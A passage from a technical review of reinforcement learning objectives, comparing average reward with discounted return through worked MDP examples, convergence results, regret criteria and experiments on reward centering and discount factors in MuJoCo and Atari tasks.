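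In a unichain MDP, a policy's average reward doesn't depend on the start state. For finding a best policy, Naik's thesis assumes only that the MDP is communicating, which is a weaker condition and isn't enough when the agent is restricted. If the looped plant had a third action that pays nothing and moves it to the other state, the MDP would be communicating, and an agent that could see the state would move to B and earn 1.5 a step from either start. A controller that can't see the state does best from A with "always 1", which averages 1 there, and best from B with "always 2". Any policy that sometimes switches spends half its time in each state and averages less than 0.75. So even in a communicating MDP, there may be no representable policy with the highest average reward from every start state.

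Many practical agents avoid this problem. A softmax policy gives every action positive probability, so in a communicating MDP it keeps returning to every state and has the same average reward from every start. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of actions 1 and 2, the plant with three actions averages (p₁ + 1.5p₂)/2 from either start. This average ranks all softmax policies, although again none reaches the upper limit of 0.75.

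| MDP | Representable policies | One average per policy? | Best policy exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unichain | Any set that contains its own limits | Yes | Yes |
| Communicating | All give every action some probability | Yes | Not always |
| Communicating | Any restricted set | Not always | Not always |
| Multichain | Any restricted set | Not always | Not always |

Naik and colleagues' claim that there is "always an optimal representable policy" is therefore guaranteed to hold only under the conditions in the first row, or when the set of policies is finite and each policy has a single average reward.

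It is unclear how often real tasks meet these conditions. A Mars rover that cracks a sensor can't return to the state in which the sensor worked, so its task isn't communicating. A designer can also make a communicating task non-communicating by accident. Kazemi and colleagues combine the environment with an automaton that tracks whether the agent has followed its formal rules. Even if the environment is communicating, the combination may not be, for example because the automaton enters a state that it never leaves. To prevent this, they allow only rules that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, and build the combination so that the agent can always return to earlier states.

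### An arbitrarily small risk

Suppose an agent runs a machine that yields a reward of 1 per step until it breaks. A broken machine yields nothing and can't be repaired. At each step, the agent can run the machine safely or recklessly. A reckless step still yields 1 but always breaks the machine. Let ε be the probability that the agent runs it recklessly at each step.

| ε | Expected steps before it breaks | Average reward | Discounted value per step, γ = 0.99 |
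|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never breaks | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |

The average reward drops from 1 to 0 as soon as ε is above zero. This is correct over an infinite life, since the machine will certainly break. But the average is then the same whether one step in ten thousand is reckless or one in ten, so it doesn't help someone who needs the machine for a year.

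Grand-Clément and Petrik warn that such jumps can make gradient methods inefficient. Here a gradient method would learn nothing, because a softmax agent always has some chance of taking a reckless step. Its average reward is therefore 0 at every parameter setting, and the gradient is zero.

Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, show that these jumps can occur only at policies that give some action zero probability. Among policies that give every action a positive probability, the average changes continuously, and the same states are transient under all of them. They use this to derive a gradient formula for multichain tasks, with a starting distribution that covers every state. The formula weights each recurring state by its long-run share of time, as usual, and adds a term for the transient states that multiplies the expected number of visits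 by the long-run average reward that follows each action.

The warehouse shows why the extra term is necessary. A controller that signs contract B with probability p, and contract A otherwise, has an average reward of 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, so the slope with respect to p is 1. The usual formula gives a slope of zero because the signing day is a zero fraction of an infinite run. The extra term multiplies one visit by the difference between the two contracts' average rewards, 2 − 1, which gives the correct slope of 1.

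Lee and Ryu also prove that an algorithm can get within any chosen margin of the best positive policies while keeping every action's probability above a small floor. This guarantee is useless for the breakable machine, because every positive policy has an average reward of 0 from the working state, while the best policy overall has an average reward of 1.

Making the break reversible removes the jump. If a repair crew restores a broken machine with probability 0.01 per step, the average becomes 0.01/(0.01 + ε), which is 0.99, 0.91 and 0.50 for the three positive values of ε. These values almost exactly match the discounted column because discounting is equivalent to restarts with probability 1 − γ, which is also 0.01. If the repair probability were one in a million per step, the average would be continuous but still fall from 1 to about 0.01 as ε rose from 0 to 0.0001. A unichain assumption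 therefore rules out the jump but still allows a very steep slope.

### What the algorithms have to assume

Value iteration is one of the simplest ways to solve an MDP with a known model. It starts with a guess for the value of each state and repeatedly replaces each guess with the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. When γ is below one, this update is a contraction, meaning that each round multiplies the largest difference between any two sets of guesses by at most γ, so all starting guesses converge to the same values. When γ = 1, the update is only guaranteed not to increase that difference.

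Suppose the planner can see the state in the original plant, which alternates between A and B. The best policy then earns 1 in A and 1.5 in B, an average of 1.25. Starting from zero, value iteration with γ = 1 gives values for (A, B) of (1, 1.5), (2.5, 2.5), (3.5, 4), (5, 5), and so on. The values grow without limit, and the increase in A's value alternates between 1 and 1.5 instead of settling at 1.25.

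Averaging each new value with the old one fixes this. The first round then gives (0.5, 0.75), and another full update would raise both values by 1.25. In *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward MDPs*, Lee and Ryu (2025) prove that this kind of averaging works in every finite MDP, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k after k rounds. Mixing in the initial guess instead of the latest values improves the rate to 1/k. In weakly communicating MDPs, no method of this type can beat that in the worst case by more than a factor of 8.

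Multichain tasks are harder because the planner must reach the best region as well as act well inside it. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, call reaching it the navigation problem. Lee and Ryu's multichain guarantee holds only after a number of rounds that grows as 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest amount by which a single wrong action can lower the best attainable average. Zurek and Chen replace 1/Δ with the largest expected number of times that any policy can take a wrong action of this kind. If contract A paid 1.999 a day instead of 1, Δ would be 0.001 and 1/Δ would be 1,000, but Zurek and Chen's measure would be 1 because a controller can sign the wrong contract only once. Their measure is never larger than 1/Δ, and it is zero when every state has the same best average.

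In *Revisiting Value Iteration*, Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann (2025) are more optimistic. They argue that if the optimal policy is unique and unichain, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round under average reward, as it does under discounting. In their tests on two small MDPs, the error kept shrinking geometrically as γ approached one. The result must also exclude periodic policies, because the alternating plant has a unique unichain optimum and plain value iteration never converges there. The bound on the number of rounds also grows with the square of the number of states, so for large tasks the guaranteed convergence is much slower than the tests suggest.

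These results weaken the complaint that average reward is computationally intractable, but they don't make its assumptions easy to check. *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs* (Tsitsiklis, 2007) shows that deciding whether an MDP fails to be unichain is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every MDP unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. A single deterministic policy with more than one recurrent class proves that an MDP isn't unichain, but an MDP with 30 states and two actions in each has about a billion deterministic policies to search. However, *On polynomial cases of the unichain classification problem for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives polynomial-time algorithms for MDPs with a state that is recurrent under every deterministic policy or absorbing under some action.

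Checking whether a known MDP is communicating is much easier, because it only requires testing whether an agent that acts at random can get from every state to every other. This check is more useful for softmax agents, because in a communicating MDP each of their policies has the same average reward from every starting state.

Policy optimisation has made similar progress under stronger assumptions. Arda and Eryilmaz prove that policy mirror descent, which moves a policy towards better actions while penalising large changes, converges at a linear rate under average reward. The guaranteed rate depends on how much the time spent in each state differs between the best policy and the current one. If the best policy spends half its time in a state where the current policy spends 0.1% of its time, the ratio is 500, and the bound may guarantee only a 0.2% reduction in error per update. Arda and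 Eryilmaz extend the result to values computed from linear features, up to the error in those values. Their method needs a number of samples that grows as 1/ε² for a margin of ε, while the best rate in Lee and Ryu's multichain paper is 1/ε⁶. At ε = 0.01 these factors are 10⁴ and 10¹², though the two bounds also contain other quantities. Arda and Eryilmaz assume that every policy keeps visiting every state and has no fixed period, which excludes the rover, the warehouse and even the original plant.

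### Fast and slow learners

Rewards over any finite period don't affect the average reward, and learning often takes only a finite period. Suppose two agents start out earning nothing in a task where mistakes can be undone. One takes 100 steps to find a policy that earns 1 per step, and the other takes a million. Both have an average reward of 1 despite the difference in learning speed.

Discounted return reflects early differences in reward, but later differences soon have almost no effect on it. At γ = 0.99, the agent that learns in 100 steps has a discounted value of about 37. An agent that took 1,000 steps would have a value of 0.004, barely above the zero for the agent that takes a million.

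Researchers who study learning speed therefore often use regret. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the gap between the reward an optimal policy could have collected and the reward the learner did collect. The two agents above have regrets of 100 and a million. If a learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, its average reward is optimal, but learners with the same optimal average can still differ in regret. After a million steps, for example, a regret of √T is 1,000 and a regret of T to the power 0.9 is about 250,000.

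Regret measured against the best policy from the start is a sensible standard only if the agent can recover from mistakes. Suppose an agent must go through one of two unmarked doors, which then lock behind it. One leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to no reward. If each door is equally likely to be the good one, every learner has an expected regret of T/2 after T steps, so regret no longer measures learning.

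The overtaking criterion compares two agents with each other, so it doesn't need an optimal policy. One agent is at least as good as another if, for any positive margin, its expected total reward eventually never trails the other's by more than that margin. The fast learner meets this criterion because it eventually leads by 999,900 and keeps that lead.

But the overtaking criterion can again leave some policies unranked. It cannot rank a policy that earns a steady 1 a day against the earlier policy whose total is alternately 0.5 behind and 0.5 ahead. If these are the only choices, no policy is optimal, even with a full table. The starting state can also matter again, as it does when bias breaks the ties in the alternating plant with equal rewards. A criterion that accounts for finite losses therefore loses some of the simplicity that made average reward attractive.

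### Judging an agent by the situations it meets

All of these criteria compare policies, or compare a learner with a policy. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, question whether a best policy should be the target. They argue that if an agent is supposed to keep learning, the environment should not have a fixed optimal policy that would let the agent stop learning. They also follow Javed and Sutton's "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than an agent can represent, so it will always appear to change unpredictably. They point out that an agent living a single life cannot return to earlier states to estimate an expected sum of rewards. A measure that doesn't depend on the starting state avoids the need for resets, but it assumes that the agent can undo what it has done.

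Their alternative replaces the MDP with a more general environment, which can be any rule that gives the probability of the next observation from the entire history and the latest action. The agent sorts histories into a finite set of internal states, and a learning rule chooses which policy over those states to use at each step. At every step the agent enters a new "world", which consists of everything that could follow from its history so far.

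Bowling and Elelimy judge the agent by asking, in each of these worlds, whether it would have done better by changing its behaviour in some systematic way. They call such a change a deviation. The simplest kind replaces whatever the learning rule chooses with one fixed policy. The regret for a deviation is

(1/T) · Σ ( expected return from step t with the deviation − expected return from step t without it ),

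where the sum runs over the steps t = 1 to T. If this regret goes to zero for every deviation in a chosen set, the agent is "hindsight rational" with respect to that set.

Each return in the formula is a discounted sum over a long but finite horizon, so the proposal isn't an argument for average reward. It discounts from the current step instead of from the start of the agent's life, and weights every step's return equally. Weighting discounted values by the stationary distribution is similar but makes γ irrelevant, whereas γ still matters here because both returns start from the states the agent actually visited.

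In the delivery van example with γ = 0.4, local jobs are worth more than driving to the farm, by 0.24 starting from the depot and 0.10 starting from the farm, although driving has the higher average reward, 1.5 against 1. A van that always drives would have a regret of 0.17 for not switching to local jobs, while one that always does local jobs would have no regret for not driving. By this standard, the discounted-optimal policy is better here. Bowling and Elelimy mention the option of setting γ to one, so that the finite horizon determines how far ahead the agent should look.

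In the looped A and B plant, the standard removes the conflict between starting states. An agent in A is judged only on what it could have done in A, so it has no regret if it follows "always 1", while an agent in B needs to follow "always 2" to have no regret. A learning agent can find out which action gives more reward without anyone choosing a starting distribution.

The two locked doors also stop being a problem, but for a less comforting reason. An agent behind the wrong door has regret only for the step at which it chose, and divided by T, that regret goes to zero as T grows. A rover that destroys itself on its first day also counts as hindsight rational, just like one that works well for years, because no deviation would help after that day and so its average regret goes to zero.

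One objection is that an agent can't observe what a deviation would have earned. Bowling and Elelimy answer that it can estimate this by reweighting the rewards it actually received, provided its choices are random enough to include the actions the deviation would take. Another objection is that a deviation would also have led to different later worlds. Bowling and Elelimy choose to ignore that effect when averaging, and ask only what the agent would have preferred in the worlds it did reach.

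Bowling and Elelimy concede that their measure does not order agents, calling this "a fair objection". Two agents in the same environment meet different situations, so lower regret doesn't show that one is better. They suggest that a partial ordering may be possible, and that benchmarks may still have to rank agents by expected discounted return. Hindsight rationality therefore also fails Naik and colleagues' test for an objective. Bowling and Elelimy offer it as a way to check whether an agent is adapting to its circumstances.

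## Experiments on the discount factor as a setting of the algorithm

An engineer who wants the highest average reward may still train an agent with a discount factor γ below one. The discounted sum is then only a means to that goal, so the engineer can choose whichever γ produces the highest average reward.

### What a shorter horizon gains and loses

Lowering γ reduces the noise the agent has to average out. If each reward carries independent random noise with a variance of 1, the noise in the discounted sum has a variance of 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 5 at γ = 0.9, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. An agent that compares two actions by sampling such sums therefore needs about ten times as many samples whenever its horizon grows tenfold. But a longer horizon also takes more account of later consequences. An effect that arrives 50 steps after the action keeps 0.5% of its size at γ = 0.9 and 61%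 at γ = 0.99. Dewanto and Gallagher trace this trade-off between variance and bias in policy gradients to 2001 papers by Baxter and Bartlett and by Kakade.

A lower γ can also keep an agent from overfitting when data is scarce. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) cites Jiang and colleagues (2015) for the point that a larger discount factor makes the space of policies more complex. With a longer horizon, more policies can be optimal under some model of the transitions, so the agent has more ways to fit noise in its data.

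For example, suppose a machine earns 2 a minute at its fast setting and 1 at its slow setting. At either setting it jams with probability 1% a minute. A jammed machine earns nothing and comes free with probability 2% a minute. The fast setting therefore earns twice as much on average. But the controller has tried each setting only 20 times, and by bad luck the machine jammed once at the fast setting and never at the slow one. The controller therefore plans as if the chance of a jam were 5% a minute at the fast setting and zero at the slow one.

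| γ | Estimated value of fast | Estimated value of slow | Choice | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14.5 | 10 | fast | 1.33 |
| 0.99 | 75 | 100 | slow | 0.67 |

The controller with the longer horizon chooses the slow setting because of the single jam and loses half its income. The shorter horizon helps only because the jam was a false warning. If the fast setting really jammed the machine 5% of the time and the slow setting never did, fast would average 0.57 a minute and slow 1, but the controller with γ = 0.9 would still choose fast.

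Dewanto and Gallagher report a bound by Petrik and Scherrer (2008) on the error that a low γ adds. If no reward is larger than R in size, the optimal discounted values at γ and at the Blackwell threshold γ_bw differ by at most

R · (γ_bw − γ) / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ_bw) ].

This bound equals R times the difference between the two effective horizons. With R = 1, a threshold of 0.99 and γ = 0.9, it is 100 − 10 = 90, which guarantees very little because no value can exceed 100. Petrik and Scherrer also argue that where most rewards are zero, a γ below the threshold is likely to help, because it removes more error from the agent's value estimates than the shorter horizon adds.

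### Training on one score and reporting another

MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which researchers train virtual robots to run, swim or stand. Zhang and Ross point out that researchers commonly train these robots on discounted return but always report undiscounted reward. The same is true of most reinforcement learning benchmarks, including Atari video games.

Dewanto and Gallagher explain why the reported score is closer to average reward than to discounted return. Experimenters usually report the total reward per run, averaged over the last few runs, and usually stop every run after the same number of steps. Dividing the score by that number of steps estimates the average reward. In a run of 1,000 steps, the last 500 rewards carry half the weight in the reported score, but only 0.7% of the weight in the discounted sum from the first step when γ = 0.99. An experimenter who wanted to report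 discounted return could instead end each run at random, with probability 1 − γ after every step.

These researchers would presumably report the discounted sum if it were their goal, so their habit of not reporting it is evidence that they want something else. We can't infer from this what the owner of a plant who faces a known interest rate wants.

It also limits what their experiments can show. In the two-choice task at γ = 0.8, an agent trained for average reward goes right and gets more undiscounted reward, while an agent trained for discounted return goes left and gets a higher discounted value from the state where it chooses. More runs would measure both results more precisely but wouldn't show which score to prefer. Experiments can show which algorithms and values of γ yield more undiscounted reward, how much data they need, and whether it is practical to drop discounting altogether.

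### Reward centering

The expansion of the discounted value contains the term g/(1 − γ), which is the same in every state when the policy has a single average reward g. This term doesn't help the agent choose between actions, but an ordinary algorithm has to learn it separately for every state. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) removes most of it by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward.

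They illustrate the sizes involved with a loop of three states, A, B and C. The step from A to B gives a reward of 3 and the other two give 0, so the average reward is 1.

| γ | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Centered values of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
| 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 | 1.01, −1.01, −0.01 |

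At γ = 0.99, the states' ordinary values are all near 100 and differ by at most about 2, so an approximation error of a few per cent could hide these differences. The centered values hardly change with γ, and they approach the biases (1, −1 and 0) as γ approaches 1.

The simplest estimate of the average is a running average of past rewards. After each reward R, the agent updates its estimate R̄ by

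R̄ ← R̄ + β(R − R̄),

where β is a small step size. This measures the average reward of the policy the agent is following, which may differ from the policy it is learning about. In one of the paper's tests, a chain of seven states, the policy to be evaluated averages 0.25 a step, but the agent collects its data with another policy that averages about 0.5. An error of 0.25 in R̄ leaves an offset of 0.25/(1 − γ) in every value, or 25 at γ = 0.99.

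For such cases the paper uses the error in the value estimates instead. With Q-learning, the updates after taking action a in state s and reaching s′ are

δ = R − R̄ + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ,

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ in the next state, α is the step size and η sets how fast R̄ moves. If the agent keeps receiving more than it predicted, both the value estimate and R̄ rise.

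Centering subtracts the same constant from every reward, which shifts all discounted values by the same amount and leaves the best policy at a given γ unchanged. In the two-choice task at γ = 0.8, Q-learning with centering still ends up going left. However, centering lets the agent use a larger γ, even γ = 1, where it becomes an average-reward algorithm. In an episodic task, subtracting a constant can change the problem. If an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, centering turns every reward into zero, so the agent no longer has an incentive to reach the goal quickly.

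The main test is a tabular queuing task. Jobs arrive with one of four priorities, and the agent accepts or rejects the job at the front of the queue. Accepting a job gives a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8, depending on its priority, but occupies a server for a random time. Rejecting it gives no reward. In 50 runs, ordinary Q-learning performed worse when γ was close to 1, while Q-learning with centering matched or beat it at every γ tested. For a wide range of η, the performance of Q-learning with centering over the training period kept improving as γ increased to 1.

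Naik and colleagues also measured the size of the learned values, using the highest action value in the states the agent visited at the end of training.

| Q-learning | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8 | 13.0 | 26.6 | 268 | 1,434 |
| Centered | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

The value at γ = 0.99 implies an average reward of about 2.7, so at γ = 0.999 the values should be around 2,700. The ordinary agent's values had reached only about half of that, which suggests it was still learning the constant when training stopped.

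Adding a constant to every reward can also make the offset large. In a continuing task, this does not change how policies rank under either the average-reward or the discounted objective. In the queuing task, shifts between −8 and 8 substantially changed the performance of ordinary Q-learning but barely affected the centered version. Since the ranking of policies stays the same, the effect on ordinary Q-learning must come from the learning process.

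Centering also makes it easier to change γ during an agent's lifetime. If γ rose from 0.99 to 0.999 in the queuing task, an ordinary agent would have to raise every value by roughly 2,400. A centered agent already has R̄, so it can start from nearly correct values. The paper proposes using a low γ while the agent is uncertain and a higher one later, but leaves such algorithms to future work.

### Fifteen robot tasks at three discount factors

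The queuing task is small enough for a table, but *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) tested neural networks on 21 continuing tasks, 15 in MuJoCo and six adapted from Atari games. It used five standard discounted algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC, PPO and DQN) and ran each combination ten times. Wan also co-wrote *Reward Centering*, so the study isn't an independent check on that paper, although its results are less favourable to centering.

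The comparisons of γ cover 60 combinations of the 15 MuJoCo tasks and the four algorithms other than DQN. In five tasks, the robot is never reset to its starting position. In another five, when the robot falls or flips over, the simulator resets it and applies a penalty of 10. In the last five, the agent decides when to reset. Each run lasted three million steps, and the score was the reward per step over the last 10,000.

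Wan and colleagues measured each result by its gain over a policy that acts at random. A change of −50% means that half of that gain disappeared, and −100% means that the agent did no better than the random policy. The table shows the change from γ = 0.99 for six of the 60 combinations. In the centered columns, the baseline is the centered algorithm at γ = 0.99.

| Task and algorithm | 0.999, not centered | 0.999, centered | 1, centered |
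|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, simulator resets, SAC | −68% | −9% | −10% |
| Walker2d, simulator resets, PPO | −37% | −2% | +5% |
| Humanoid, agent resets, DDPG | −11% | −25% | −61% |
| HumanoidStandup, no resets, SAC | −56% | −51% | −54% |
| SpecialAnt, no resets, TD3 | −60% | −66% | −53% |
| Swimmer, no resets, SAC | +685% | +63% | +51% |

The table has no column for γ = 1 without centering because the value estimates could grow without limit. Counting the combinations that lost more than 10% gives more information.

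| Resets | Combinations | 0.999, not centered | 0.999, centered | 1, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the simulator | 20 | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| By the agent | 20 | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| None | 20 | 8 | 7 | 9 |

In the tasks with resets, centering the rewards removed most of the harm from a large γ. Most of that harm therefore came from the difficulty of learning a large constant. An engineer who centers the rewards has much less reason to keep γ low.

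In the tasks without resets, centering made little difference. Three of them, Swimmer, HumanoidStandup and SpecialAnt, account for almost all the large losses. Wan and colleagues suggest that because none of the algorithms solved these tasks even at γ = 0.99, raising γ further only made the tasks harder. *Reward Centering* found no loss of long-run performance as γ approached one, but its tasks were smaller. Wan and colleagues conclude that tuning γ may still be worthwhile in complex tasks.

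Other changes tested in the same experiments show that much of the difficulty is unrelated to γ. In HumanoidStandup, the robot often stayed in one low position for a long time because the agent explored too little to get out of it. Adding random resets with a small probability per step raised SAC's gain over a random policy by 201%. In Swimmer, one of the robot's angles kept drifting, so the network kept receiving input values it had not been trained on. Wrapping the angles to stay within one full turn, which leaves the physics unchanged, raised SAC's gain by 1,027%, more than any change of γ did.

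At their best settings, the centered algorithms usually matched or beat the ordinary ones. The average improvement on the 15 MuJoCo tasks was 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. SAC's average is so high because it improved by 2,273% on Swimmer, where ordinary SAC barely beat a random policy. On the other 14 tasks, its average improvement was 7%. On the six Atari games, DQN improved by 11% on average.

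Adding 100 to every reward, which adds 10,000 to every value at γ = 0.99, hurt performance much more than raising γ did. On Humanoid with simulator resets, SAC did worse than random without centering and lost 3% with it.

### Average-reward algorithms against discounted ones

Wan and colleagues did not test algorithms designed for average reward, but Zhang and Ross had done so in 2021 with ATRPO, an average-reward version of TRPO. They proved that TRPO's guarantee of improvement becomes uninformative for average reward as γ approaches one. Their replacement guarantee depends on Kemeny's constant, which measures how fast the agent moves around its states. It is the expected number of steps to reach a state drawn from the stationary distribution, and it is the same from every starting state.

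They trained both algorithms on three MuJoCo robots for ten million steps, with ten random seeds each. During training, a robot that fell received a penalty of 100 and continued from a random starting position. After training, they ran each robot until it fell or reached a step limit, and added up the rewards without discounting.

On HalfCheetah, the simplest of the three, TRPO with its best γ did as well as ATRPO. On Ant, ATRPO did much better. On Humanoid, ATRPO scored 50.1% more than TRPO with a limit of 1,000 steps and 913% more with a limit of 10,000. TRPO's best discount factor was 0.99 on HalfCheetah and Ant and 0.95 on Humanoid, and raising it further did not reliably help.

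The 913% gain comes mainly from staying upright. In runs of up to 10,000 steps, the discounted Humanoid agents fell after 883 steps on average, while the average-reward agents completed all 10,000 steps with all ten seeds. In the example that Zhang and Ross plot, the discounted agent ran faster at first. At γ = 0.95, a penalty of 100 for a fall 100 steps away counts for only 0.6, so a discounted agent has little reason to give up speed now for balance later. Critics of discounting predict this kind of loss, but it is this large only because the score stops accumulating when the robot falls.

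*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) adapts SAC, which gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions random, to maximise average reward. On six MuJoCo robots with 20 seeds each, the new algorithm learned faster and reached higher scores than three earlier average-reward algorithms, including ATRPO. Some of the earlier algorithms failed to learn anything useful on Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. The paper shows these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores. Because all four algorithms maximise average reward, the comparison measures the benefit of the other changes, such as the bonus for randomness, and does not test the effect of discounting.

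Adamczyk and colleagues show that a poorly chosen γ can hurt performance. Ordinary SAC scored badly on Swimmer at the usual setting of 0.99. It solved the task after careful tuning, but its performance, averaged over 30 seeds, remained very sensitive to γ. An average-reward algorithm has no γ to tune, although it has settings of its own, such as the penalty for a reset.

An older result gives a reason to doubt that gains like ATRPO's come from the objective. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (2002) compared discounted and average-reward versions of temporal-difference learning, a method for estimating a policy's values. They represented each value as a weighted sum of fixed features called basis functions. They attributed the average-reward version's greater speed in some earlier experiments to badly scaled basis functions in the discounted version, in particular the constant function, which has the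 same value in every state.

The centering updates show how scaling could have this effect. Write U(s) = V(s) + R̄/(1 − γ), where V is the centered value estimate. Substituting this into the centered error gives

R − R̄ + γV(s′) − V(s) = R + γU(s′) − U(s),

which is the ordinary discounted error for U. A centered learner is therefore an ordinary discounted learner whose estimates share a common part, R̄/(1 − γ). Each update moves this common part by ηαδ/(1 − γ). A constant feature of size c, with a weight of its own, would move it by c²αδ. The two learners are identical if c² = η/(1 − γ). With η = 1, this means a constant of 10 at γ = 0.99 and about 32 at γ = 0.999. With the usual constant of 1, the common part moves 1,000 times more slowly at γ = 0.999.

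*Reward Centering* argues that a constant feature would not bring the same benefit as centering because its weight interacts with all the others. By the algebra above, this is true of a constant of ordinary size but not of one that grows with the horizon. The match between the constant feature and centering is exact only for the plain update that uses δ to adjust R̄. It does not cover a running average of rewards or the more complicated optimisers used with neural networks. At γ = 1, no finite constant reproduces centering.

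ATRPO also subtracts an estimate of the average reward from the rewards, but the TRPO baseline did not. Zhang and Ross therefore changed both the discount factor and the reward centering at once. A fairer baseline would be TRPO with centered rewards and the γ that works best for it.

The nearest available test is of Wan and colleagues' centered PPO, which subtracts the average reward and limits the size of its policy changes much as TRPO does. On the versions of HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid with simulator resets, it earned 17%, 15% and 9% less undiscounted reward at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.99. The algorithms, penalties and lengths of training differ from Zhang and Ross's, and with only ten runs per setting, chance could have affected the results. But they make it plausible that much of ATRPO's advantage came from subtracting the average reward and not from dropping the discount.
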